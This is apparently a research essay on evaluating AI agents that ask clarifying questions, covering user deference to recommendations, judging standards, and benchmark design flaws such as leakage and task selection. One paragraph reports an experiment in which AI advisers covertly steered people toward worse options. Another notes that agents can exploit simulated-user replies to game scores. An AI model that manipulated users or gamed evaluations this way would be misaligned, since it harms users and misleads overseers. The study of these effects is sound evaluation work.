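The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to an agent that asks "Calendar or financial quarters? (Calendar recommended)", because the manager knows when her company's year starts and a recommendation is unlikely to change her answer. The trial is much closer to questions of judgment, such as how strictly a website should check its reviews, where the task giver may have no view until she reads the options. Such a question also takes a second to answer, which leaves less time for second thoughts than an hour with the data does. The real overseer in Zhou and colleagues' experiment accepted two such recommendations.

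People also follow recommendations when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a 233-person experiment, published in *PNAS* in September, in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Participants' preferences moved towards that option by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called those advisers helpful. This experiment also tested persuasion in conversation rather than a choice from a list.

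Zheng and colleagues found that people checked an assistant's response less carefully after answering clarifying questions. Everyone in their experiment sent the same prewritten request and evaluated a prepared response, but only one group answered two questions in between. So besides committing the overseer to an option, answering may make her less likely to catch a misreading when she checks the response.

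To see how much deference would matter, suppose the agent recommends calendar quarters, which the manager wants with probability 0.7. She always accepts if she wants them, and accepts with probability d if she doesn't. The agent then carries out her answer without mistakes.

| d | She accepts the recommendation | Recommendation is right, given that she accepted | Work matches her answer | Work matches what she wanted |
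|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 89% | 100% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 80% | 100% | 82% |

At d = 0.6, the rate at which the analysts switched when the agent disagreed, her "yes" raises the probability that calendar quarters are right only from 70% to 80%. After a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the net gain from the question is 0.02. At d = 0.1, which seems more plausible for a fact she knows, the net gain is 0.17. An answer that goes against the recommendation is much better evidence, because deference can't explain it.

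The work matches the answer perfectly in every row, but that doesn't show whether the agent did what she wanted. Her answer may just reflect the agent's preference, which the agent then carries out with her approval. Experiments with simulated users mostly miss this problem because the simulated users answer from a hidden text that contains the intended reading. Anyone who relies on a score from such an experiment is assuming that d is close to zero.

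Collecting answers from more people doesn't help if they all use the same agent. When the Anthropic team ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten managers who accept its recommendations would agree with each other, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. Asking first is easy to do in a clarifying question, but someone who doesn't understand the choice loses the help of a recommendation.

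Experimenters could also measure deference directly by adding the coin flip to the questions, so that half the participants see one option marked as recommended and half see the other. In the model above, the difference between the two groups in how often they choose an option is exactly d. A few dozen people would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one on the analysts. A question set with a high d would need some check on the finished work besides the participants' answers.

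## Judging the work when the request had more than one reading

The manager in the sales example may give an answer that doesn't match what she wanted, by mistake or because she went along with the agent's recommendation. The judge then has to decide whether the finished table should match what she wanted at the start, what she said when the agent asked, or any reasonable reading of "sales by quarter".

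In many evaluations, the judge sees only the request and the finished work, so nobody decides which reading of the request to score against. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the missing information matters to judges.

### Judging with and without the missing context

The team sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmarks for chat models. GPT-4o classified 18% of them as missing essential information and 19% as matters of opinion, but only 2% as ambiguous in the narrow sense, like "What is a transformer?" Three models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. For each of these, the models wrote about nine follow-up questions with sets of plausible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question might be about high blood pressure. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each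 other. People who checked a sample judged 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Six models from 2024, all long superseded, then competed in three pairs. In one condition nobody saw the follow-up answers, in another only the judge did, and in the third the models and the judge did. Five model judges compared each pair of responses to all 1,881 queries. Three people judged each comparison on 100 queries per pair and condition, for 2,700 human ratings. The table gives the percentage of queries each model won, and the rest are ties.

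| Pair and judges | Nobody sees the answers | Judge only | Models and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash** | | | |
| People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Model judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B** | | | |
| People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Model judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| **Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large** | | | |
| People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
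| Model judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Showing the answers to the human judges alone changed no winner. When the models had the answers too, the winner changed in two of the three pairs. So these reversals seem to come mainly from GPT-4o and Gemma making better use of the extra information when they wrote their responses. The human samples are small.

Model judges changed their verdicts more easily. When only the model judges saw the follow-up answers, the winner changed in all three pairs, although one pair, Claude and Llama, had been nearly tied. Part of this may be because the prompt gave them a new marking scheme as well as new information. It told them to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that met more of them.

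When judges had the answers, agreement rose by 3 to 11 percentage points among models and by 3 to 9 among people, though only one of the human gains was statistically significant. Agreement here is the share of votes that match the majority, which is high even for judges who choose at random. Five judges choosing randomly between two responses would average 69% and three would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie. Without the answers, model judges scored 64% to 73% and people 66% to 71%, so they agreed little more than chance, if at all. With the answers, people reached 71% to 76%, which is still close to chance.

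The judges also explained their choices in writing. When they had context, the share of explanations that relied on surface features such as style, tone, formatting and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and judges more often mentioned relevance or correctness.

Nobody had really asked the follow-up questions, though, and a model made up the answers. In a real exchange, the answer can be wrong.

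### Three standards of correctness

After an exchange, a judge can compare the work with one of three things:

- **The original brief** is the intended reading as it stood at the start.
- **The amended brief** is the original brief, changed by whatever the task giver said during the run.
- **Any defensible reading** covers every understanding of the request that was reasonable given what the agent knew when it did the work.

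Most of the experiments with simulated users judge the work against the original brief. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also uses an amended one. Its agents shop online for someone wearing a camera, and if she revises her request midway, a program checks the final cart against the revised version. LHAW's filter for variants that had become new tasks allows for defensible readings before scoring starts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes scoring in which judges select every option they find reasonable instead of just one.

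Suppose the hidden brief calls for sales by financial quarter, but the manager mistakenly answers "calendar" when an agent asks which kind of quarter to use. The table shows how four agents would fare.

| Agent | Original brief | Amended brief | Any defensible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears "calendar", uses calendar quarters | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Doesn't ask, guesses financial quarters | Correct | Correct | Correct |
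| Doesn't ask, guesses calendar quarters | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Asks, hears "calendar", uses financial quarters anyway | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

If judges score against the original brief, the agent that followed the manager's answer fails because of her mistake, while the one that ignored her passes. Only the amended brief lets judges attribute the error to her as the overseer, because the agent followed her wrong answer. If judges accept any defensible reading, they blame nobody, although the manager still takes the wrong figures into her meeting.

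The amended brief has to be specific to each run. If the experimenters applied the manager's answer of "calendar quarters" to every agent, the agent that guessed financial quarters would fail for disobeying an answer it never received.

The choice of standard also changes how useful asking appears. In the earlier example, the likelier reading had a 70% chance of being right, and answers were misleading 5% of the time. Over 100 such tasks, and with no penalty for questions, the number of correct results would be:

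| Standard | Agent guesses | Agent asks | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brief | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Amended brief | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Any defensible reading | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An experimenter who accepts any defensible reading can't measure the value of asking questions, and if asking is penalized, an agent that guesses would score higher than one that asks. Scoring against the amended brief hides bad answers to the agent's questions, including any the agent induced by recommending an option. An overseer would do best to report the scores under both the original and the amended brief. The difference, five tasks here, is the number of times an answer misled the agent.

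Scoring against the original brief also gives full marks to a lucky guess. In *EgoUseBench*, some requests fit several objects in view, and the agent can ask which one the wearer means. In 69 of the 78 successful runs on these tasks, the agent chose while the request was still ambiguous. The brief itself can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what her other flights cost. Her two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, or $708 in total. The benchmark required $1,628, which included reservations she had asked to cancel, so a correct answer failed.

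Judges may also disagree about which readings are defensible. Malaviya's team had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses suited different kinds of user. The ratings were highest for Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users, although they correlated only weakly to moderately with human judges' ratings. A judge who assumes a typical user of this kind may find a reading natural that would surprise many of the people who send the request.

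### What a transcript can settle

To apply the amended brief, a judge needs a record of what the task giver said. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Its agents do 101 command-line tasks with a simulated user who follows a script. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the script, the whole conversation and snapshots of the files, and evaluates the agent and the simulated user separately. If the simulated user approves something that isn't in the script and the agent makes a mistake by acting on that approval, the judge must attribute the mistake to the simulated user.

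In 98% of the audited runs, the judge found no simulator deviation that harmed the evaluation. A separate program sets the task score by checking the final state of the files against the complete instructions. An agent misled by a bad approval therefore still fails the task, and the judge can only flag the affected collaboration marks.

Human task givers probably cause more of these failures. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) analyzed 483 sessions in which people played airline or shop customers and GPT-5.2 was the agent. The agent succeeded in 61% of them. The researchers used a language model to help sort the failures by cause, and about 21% of the classified failures were the customer's fault. An ordinary success rate would count these, roughly eight in every hundred sessions, as the agent's failures.

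A model can still be at fault when it acts on a user's answer. In one example, a simulated customer gave the wrong reservation and asked for four bags instead of three. The researchers blamed the customer because the agent had followed "explicit but incorrect instructions". In another, a customer said that the airline had canceled her flight, and the agent gave her a refund she wasn't entitled to. The researchers blamed the agent because it could have checked the flight's status.

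The same distinction matters for the sales report. If the agent has no other information, it can accept the answer "calendar". If the folder contains five years of reports, all by financial quarter, the agent should probably point this out before building the table. A judge using the amended brief therefore needs a rule for when an agent has to question an answer.

Without such a record, the simulated user's mistakes affect the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. When the simulated user strayed from its goal, the agent's pass rate fell by about 52 percentage points. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, checks its simulated callers because a caller who departs from the brief can make the agent fail "through no fault of its own".

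### New disputes

When the user's answer is vague, the judge has to interpret it as well as the original request. If the manager replies "the usual quarters", the judge has to work out what is usual at her company. Sometimes the agent's question causes the vague answer. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) counts it as an agent error when a question is too vague for the user to give useful guidance, or when the agent asks several questions at once and then mixes up the answers. If the agent asks "Calendar or financial quarters, and should I leave out returns?" and the manager types "yes", most judges would probably blame the agent.

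Some answers add requirements to the task. The manager might say "Financial, and add last year for comparison." A table without last year's figures would then miss part of the amended brief, but a table with them can fail a strict check against the original, as an extra item in the cart does in *EgoUseBench*. *RealCLI* avoids the problem by forbidding the simulated user to invent requirements, but real managers often add them.

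Combining old and new instructions is also hard for agents. In *RealCLI*, models passed 98.8% of situations where the user changed the requirements several times in a row, but only 54.4% of those where they had to retain an earlier constraint and 29.3% of those where instructions from different messages conflicted. Judges have to resolve the same conflicts before marking the work, and two careful judges may well resolve them differently.

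A judge who reads the transcript may also be tempted to reward the model for asking. Some scoring systems do this openly. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), the evaluator reads the dialogue and scores whether the model noticed that the query was unclear, how efficiently it clarified the query, and whether it succeeded at the task. This is useful as long as the scores stay separate, because in a single total, good questions can make up for bad work.

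Huang and colleagues come close to this in *AM-Bench*. Their estimate of the benefit of asking credits a run for its question even if the question goes unanswered or the run times out.

*RealCLI* shows that an agent can communicate well and still deliver work that breaks a constraint. When an agent failed to retain a constraint, the finished work usually broke it too. Yet 53.3% of these cases with applicable communication checks passed all of them, so the agent had responded properly to the constraint in the conversation and then delivered work that ignored it. The reverse was even more common, as 91% of successful runs failed at least one collaboration check.

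In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o sees the conversation, a reference answer and the model's final response, and judges only whether the response is correct. This leaves little room to reward politeness, but it also ties the verdict to the reference answer, even if the user has said something different. Experimenters could measure how much the conversation biases judges by having them grade the same response twice, once with the transcript and once with only the request as amended by the user's answers, and counting how often the verdict changes.

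### Stating an assumption instead of asking

An agent can also build the table by calendar quarter without asking and write above it, "These are calendar quarters. Tell me if you meant the financial year." OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, recommended this for trivial questions in the version that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. Under that version, the model should normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request was completely unclear.

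If judges score against the original brief, a wrong assumption is still wrong even when the agent states it clearly. Judges who accept any defensible reading would pass the table, though some would require the note stating the assumption. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models recognize questions they can't fully answer. When a question is unclear, it counts asking for clarification or covering several readings as recognizing the problem, but not giving a single answer with no disclaimer.

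Whether the note is better than a question depends on whether the manager reads it. In the earlier arithmetic, a misreading that she catches and has corrected loses 0.3 of the score, and one that she misses loses all of it. If she notices a wrong assumption with probability s, stating it loses

(1 − p) × (1 − 0.7s)

on average, where p is again the chance that the assumption is right. Asking loses 0.15. At p = 0.9, stating the assumption loses at most 0.1, so it always beats asking. At p = 0.7, it does so only if she would notice a wrong assumption more than 71% of the time, or 86% if she would be just as likely to catch a table based on her own mistaken answer. If the agent has already emailed the table to the board, the note comes too late and is no better than a silent guess.

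The evidence from agents that state assumptions is not encouraging, but hard to interpret. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the web and write long reports. Most often, the agents didn't notice that anything was missing. In three of the four conditions, reports lost more quality when the agent noticed the gap and stated an assumption than when it noticed nothing. The researchers suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when the ambiguity is more serious, which seems likely. The scoring also compares each report with the complete question, so agents get no credit for giving readers the chance to correct a stated assumption.

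Unstated assumptions are hard to spot in such reports. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't fall significantly when details were missing from the request, so a reader could check every source and still not notice that the report answered a different question.

Another option is for the model to do the work for every reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list the possible interpretations of a request with an answer to each. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. On ambiguous requests, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model covers, so giving one of two earns 0.5. On clear requests, the reward is the share of the model's answers that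 are right, so adding a wrong second answer to the right one also earns 0.5.

Giving an answer for each reading works well when there are few readings, as in the test data, where ambiguous questions had a little over two answers on average. The manager would get two tables and use the one she needs. With three open points and two readings of each, she would get eight tables and would probably rather answer a question.

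## Comparing runs with questions and runs without

A model that solves 60% of its tasks when it may ask questions has done well if it solves 30% without asking and 65% with complete instructions, but badly if those figures are 58% and 95%. The experiments covered so far differ in which of these comparisons they include, as do two tests of agents that search the web.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions whose wording fits both a famous thing and the obscure one intended, such as baseball and the Swiss sport of Hornussen. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, each with one to three steps made vague.

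| Experiment | Who answers | What counts as correct | Price or limit | Kinds of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW, Scale AI | GPT-4.1, from the original task | Tests for the original task | None | Full-specification, no-question, question-allowed |
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues | A template message | LHAW's tests | None | Full-specification, no-question, forced-answer; question-allowed on seven tasks |
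| HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, from a list of gaps | Tests or query results | Irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 | Full-specification, no-question, question-allowed |
| *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues | GPT-4o, from the original report | The software's tests | None | Full-specification, no-question, question-allowed |
| *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 as a customer | Reward for the unchanged goal | One to three messages; price per unit of attention | No-question, question-allowed |
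| *InteractComp*, Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o: "yes", "no" or "I don't know" | Match with a reference answer | Ten rounds, shared with searches | Full-specification, no-question, question-allowed |
| DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, with a prepared clue | Match with a reference answer | None | Question-allowed; full-specification for five models |
| *LLMs Get Lost*, Laban and colleagues | A model that reveals fragments | Each task's own checks | One fragment per message | Full-specification, forced-answer |
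| Decision tree, Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 as a non-expert | Share of hidden requirements met | None | No-question, question-allowed |
| Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues | People, or a model fitted to them | Loss against the best plan | 15 replies | Full-specification, question-allowed |
| *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya and colleagues | GPT-4o, unasked | Which of two responses judges prefer | None | No-question, forced-answer at the start |

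Except in *Contextualized Evaluations*, the experimenters fix the correct result before the run starts, and most score against the original brief even if the task giver says something different during the run. Most also create the gap by taking a complete task and deleting part of it or making part of it vague. So every gap has an answer that the task giver knows, which isn't guaranteed with a real request.

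The scores differ in how many tries they allow (three for pass@3, one for most of the others) and in their mix of tasks. On MCP-Atlas, asking raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass@3 from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical variants, from 73% to 77% on the divergent ones and from 90% to 100% on the benign ones. Scale AI chose a mix of 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign variants, which gives the published gain of 31 points. With the mix it chose for SWE-Bench Pro (31, 34 and 35), the same results would have given a gain of 22 points.

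### What each difference measures

With the same model and the same tasks, subtracting one kind of run from another isolates one thing that can go wrong.

| Difference | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-specification − no-question | The cost of the missing information | Choosing tasks by how models scored on them |
| Question-allowed − no-question | The effect of permission to ask | Other changes to the prompt; a user who says too much |
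| Forced-answer − question-allowed | Losses from not asking, or asking late or about the wrong thing | A forced answer that is itself late or unclear |
| Full-specification − forced-answer | Losses from using the answer badly or getting it late | An answer that stands out more than the same words in a long task |

Suppose 100 managers each ask an agent for a table of sales by quarter. With complete instructions, the agent gets 90 tables right. When the instructions leave out a detail, it gets 60 right if it can't ask about it, 70 if it can, and 84 if it receives the answer right after its first step. So the agent gets 30 fewer tables right without the detail, and permission to ask recovers 10 of them. Of the other 20, it loses 14 by not asking, asking too late or asking the wrong thing, and 6 because it uses the answer badly or has already started.

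No experiment in the table has all four kinds of run on the same tasks. The one by Gulati and colleagues comes closest, but its forced-answer scores are pass@3 on 30 TheAgentCompany variants, while its free-session scores are for single attempts on seven tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of the free sessions, which corresponds to a pass@3 of up to 30% if its successes were spread evenly. Agents given the answer at the 10% mark had a pass@3 of 0.11 when the goal was missing and 0.23 when an input was missing. Depending on how evenly the free-session successes were spread, asking freely was either no better than a forced answer or clearly better.

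*InteractComp* has a variant that refuses the agent's final answer until it has asked a minimum number of questions. On 50 of the benchmark's questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight times. (The paper also gives the starting figure as 14%, but that comes from runs limited to five rounds.) GPT-4o-mini got worse under the same kind of rule. So GPT-5's main problem was that it didn't ask, while GPT-4o-mini, which already spent 74% of its rounds on questions, asked badly. Both models have long been superseded.

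### Complete instructions with permission to ask

None of these comparisons measures whether the model asks unnecessary questions. An agent that always asks one question behaves the same on underspecified tasks as an agent that asks one only when something is missing. If half of 100 tasks have complete instructions, the first agent asks 100 questions and the second asks 50. With a penalty of 0.1 points per question, the first agent loses 5 more points and gains nothing from the extra questions.

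To measure how the option to ask affects a model that already has complete instructions, an experimenter has to give it both, then compare its score and number of questions with those from an ordinary full-specification run. Experiments seldom include such a run. *Ambig-SWE* comes close. Its models asked questions on up to 46% of complete issues under the neutral prompt, but it recorded only their first three turns. Tao and colleagues count a question at an unambiguous step as an error, but the surrounding steps are ambiguous, so a model has reason to suspect ambiguity there too.

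LHAW's benign variants are another partial substitute, since agents solve them without the missing detail. On the 20 benign variants from MCP-Atlas, the five models averaged 94% both with and without the question tool. GPT-5.2, which asked the most, fell from 95% without the tool to 85% with it, a difference of only two variants. Benign variants do lack a detail, so asking about it isn't entirely needless.

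### The share that asking recovers

A natural summary is the *recovered share*, which is the gain from permission to ask divided by the cost of the missing information:

recovered share = (question-allowed − no-question) / (full-specification − no-question).

For Claude Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, pass@3 was 47 without questions, 78 with them and 100 with complete instructions, so asking recovered 31 of 53 points, or 58%. This share is easily confused with the ratio of the score with questions to the score with complete instructions, which is 78% here and always higher. *Ambig-SWE* reports a ratio of this second kind, 89%, for Claude Sonnet 4.

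| Model, MCP-Atlas pass@3 | Complete | Recovered points | Recovered share | Share if the complete score were 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 31 of 53 | 58% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 32 of 58 | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 26 of 54 | 48% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 32 of 48 | 67% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 21 of 49 | 43% | – |

Sonnet 4.5's gain is almost the same as those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It seems to recover the most because it had less to recover, so a similar gain is a larger share of the amount.

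GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro score 100 largely because of how Scale AI chose the tasks. It kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that each of these three models had solved at least once in three attempts. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and a new set of attempts would probably score lower. Scale AI didn't use Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to choose tasks, so their scores of 87 and 93 are fairer.

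SWE-Bench Pro gives an idea of the size of this effect. Its tasks passed the same kind of filter, with GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as reference models. Their published scores with complete instructions are 88, 96 and 93, an average of about 92. Scores from the filtering attempts would all be 100, so these must come from separate attempts. The last column of the table applies the 92 average to MCP-Atlas. This puts Opus 4.5 ahead of Sonnet 4.5, although neither model's question-asking has changed.

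### Selection at the other end

Choosing tasks by their failures causes the opposite problem. LHAW calls a variant outcome-critical if three runs without questions all fail. Some of those failures will be due to bad luck, so the model would solve a few of the variants in another three runs without questions.

This may matter for the largest gain on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's 22 points. In its no-question runs, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69. The class definitions would guarantee this result if the variants had been sorted using GPT-5.2's own runs. The whole gain comes from the 31 outcome-critical variants. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro solved 45%, 39% and 26% of them without asking, so GPT-5.2 would probably have solved some on a second try without asking too.

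The model would probably have failed some of the other 69 on a second try, but it solved every one in the question-allowed runs. With complete instructions, it had scored only 84% on the originals of the divergent variants. The answers to its questions may have been that useful, or the team may have rerun only the outcome-critical variants. Either way, a fresh set of no-question runs after the sorting would show how much of the gain is real.

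Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking and that at least one model nearly always solved with the answers. Claude Opus 4.6's no-question score was somewhere between 0 and 5%, so it recovered 40% to 43% of the loss on SQL tasks and 7% to 14% on software tasks. *InteractComp* rewrote any question that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer by searching. GPT-5 then scored 9.5% with search alone, 13.7% when it could also ask questions, and 67.9% when given the hidden facts, so asking recovered 7% of the loss.

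The figures 58%, 43% and 7% each depend on which tasks the experimenters excluded and on what the user was allowed to say, so reading them as a ranking of models would be a mistake.

### A gain without a single question

Gemini 3 Flash's checkpoint score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 7.0 points when it had the question tool, although it never asked a question. The other three models, which did ask, gained 4.9, 7.5 and 8.1 points there, so their gains are hard to distinguish from Gemini's.

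Chance is the obvious explanation. Pass@3 for the same runs fell by one point, and scores for smaller groups changed much more. When Flash asked no questions, its pass@3 fell 4 points on the outcome-critical variants, rose 9 on the divergent ones and fell 8 on the benign ones. Its checkpoint score rose 19 points on the 12 variants with missing context, which is a reason for caution when reading LHAW's results by type of missing information.

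The prompt may also have contributed. The no-question runs presumably lacked Scale AI's warning about an automatic grader, and an agent that expects a strict grader may check its work more carefully. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by repeating the no-question runs, once with the original prompt and once with the warning. Providing a tool that replies "I don't know" to every question would also separate them, and would show how asking affects a model that learns nothing from the replies.

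The MCP-Atlas gains in checkpoint score (17 to 23 points) are well above a 7-point rise from nothing, as is the 14-point average gain in reward that Zhang and colleagues found over eight models and 382 tasks. The changes on TheAgentCompany (−2.8 to 8.1 points) are not, and they come from only 13 original tasks. In *InteractComp*, the eight models tested both ways gained an average of 1.4 points from permission to ask, or about three questions out of 210.

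Noise varies between benchmarks, so 7 points isn't a universal threshold. As a rough estimate for pass@3, if each of 100 variants independently had a 70% chance of success, two sets of runs under identical conditions could easily differ by up to 13 points. The true range is narrower, since models always solve some variants and never solve others. GPT-5.2's 22-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro is outside that range, so the main remaining doubt about that result is how the variants were sorted.

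### Runs that asked and runs that didn't

When the model is allowed to ask questions, it is easy but misleading to compare the scores of runs in which it asked with those in which it didn't. The model chose when to ask, and whatever led it to ask may also have affected its chance of success.

Suppose an agent faces 100 underspecified tasks. In 40 of them, it is obvious that information is missing, and the missing information is fairly easy to guess. In the other 60, the agent doesn't notice that anything is missing.

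| | Obvious gap (40 tasks) | Hidden gap (60 tasks) | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to ask | Asks, solves 36 | Doesn't ask, solves 18 | 54 |
| No permission | Guesses, solves 32 | Guesses, solves 18 | 50 |

Permission to ask raised the agent's success rate by 4 points. Comparing runs with questions to runs without overstates that benefit, because the agent succeeds in 90% of the runs in which it asks and 30% of those in which it doesn't, a gap of 60 points. The comparison can also understate the benefit if a model asks mainly when it is already in trouble.

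Tao and colleagues make the comparison on 146 ambiguous steps that nine models of early 2026 all reached. Models got past the step 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed after at most three searches, and 51.9% when they guessed after more. The paper concludes that clarification substantially improves success, which is probably true, partly because the simulated user's clue is written to single out the right candidate. But the gap of about 40 points isn't a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

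The remedy is to analyze runs *by assigned condition*, counting each run under the treatment the experimenter gave it, whether or not the model asked a question. DiscoBench allows this because it tested ten models under two prompts, a neutral one and one that warned them about ambiguity. The warning raised the average number of questions per task from 0.55 to 1.05. The share of steps passed rose from 50.1% to 57.6%, and the share of correct final answers rose from 28.6% to 33.7%.

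For some models the two analyses disagree sharply. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 97.8% of the steps where it searched and asked, and between 55% and 58% of those where it guessed. But the warning nearly doubled its questions, from 0.58 to 1.05 per task, while its final accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. It passed more of the intermediate steps with the warning, so the questions may have helped on individual steps without improving the final answers. Final accuracy is the better guide to whether to add the warning, and it shows no benefit for this model.

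Dividing the gain from permission to ask by the ask rate gives a valid estimate of the effect on the runs that asked, provided that permission changes nothing in the runs without a question. In the invented example, this gives 4 / 0.4 = 10 points, which is correct because asking took the agent from 32 to 36 on 40 tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the assumption seems false. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12% of its runs and gained 7.5 checkpoint points, or 62.5 points per run that asked. If those had been average runs, their score would have risen from 48 to about 110, above the maximum of 100.

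### What the simulated user gives away

The measured gain from letting the model ask questions is also too high if the simulated user reveals more than a real task giver would, a problem known as *leakage*. None of the experiments in the table reports how much of its gain came from leakage.

Ask2Decide comes closest to directly counting the facts a simulated user volunteers. GPT-6.1 Sol uncovered 52% of the relevant facts before its first plan, and the simulated operator had volunteered a quarter of those. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since real people in that experiment disclosed about as many facts per reply. But the amount disclosed does affect results, since switching between reserved and forthcoming customers reversed the effect of Zhang and colleagues' method on GPT-6 Astra.

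The second set of tasks adds a little evidence. These are research questions on which the user holds between 2 and 20 hidden clues and releases one per question. Budgets cut the attention cost by 15.6% and the reward by 3.1 points on these tasks, compared with 54% and 4.7 points in customer service, where one reply can reveal several preferences. Leakage could explain why budgets cut the attention cost so much more in customer service, but the tasks, the models and the sizes of the budgets also differ.

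*InteractComp* takes the strictest precautions. The user can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and has a list of facts about the target instead of the answer. The agent is also instructed not to propose a complete answer for confirmation, since it could otherwise try the candidates one by one. The program doesn't seem to enforce this rule, though.

One way to check for leakage is to see whether a model does better with questions than with complete instructions. GPT-5.2 did on SWE-Bench Pro, scoring 91% with questions and 88% with complete instructions. The difference could be due to leakage, luck, how the variants were sorted, or the averaging of one score over 100 variants and the other over 75 original tasks. If this happened in *Ambig-SWE*, the cause would be easier to guess, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing. An experimenter can also send the simulated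 user a deliberately vague question, such as "Anything else?", and count how many of the hidden details it reveals.

An agent can also learn from replies what the judge will check. In HiL-Bench, the reply "irrelevant question" means that a detail doesn't affect the score. An agent can therefore ask about ten details, follow the three answers it gets, and decide the other seven however it likes, even though a real manager would have an opinion on some of them. Ask-F1 penalizes this strategy, but pass@3 doesn't. Scale AI's simulated user is similarly supposed to answer only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tell the agent to use its best judgment.

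If the simulated user answers only questions about details that matter, the agent can infer from an answer that the detail matters. Letting the simulated user also answer some questions about details that make no difference fixes this, and Ask2Decide does so with decoy facts.

### Unequal information between runs

A full-specification run is a fair ceiling only if a model could, in principle, get the same information by asking. In *InteractComp* it could hardly do so. For the Hornussen question, the full-specification run gives the model a paragraph of facts, including that players strike a plastic puck with a whip-like swing on a fan-shaped field about 300 meters long. In the question-allowed run, the agent has to think of asking whether the object is a puck, and gets a one-word answer. Each question also takes up one of its ten rounds, which it could have used for a search.

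Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence for the gap between 13.7% and the roughly 70% that the best models reach with all the facts. The results from forcing GPT-5 to ask questions only partly support this. It reached only 40% even when it had to ask at least eight questions, and some of the remaining gap must come from how little yes-or-no answers can convey.

The two runs don't seem to cover the same questions either. All eight published scores with the hidden facts match a whole number of correct answers out of 193, whereas GPT-5's score with search alone matches a whole number out of 210. If the 17 questions missing from the run with the hidden facts were hard, the ceiling is too high. If GPT-5 had failed all of them, its 67.9% with the hidden facts would be 62.4%, and the measured loss from missing information would shrink by 5.5 points, more than the 4.2 points gained from permission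 to ask.
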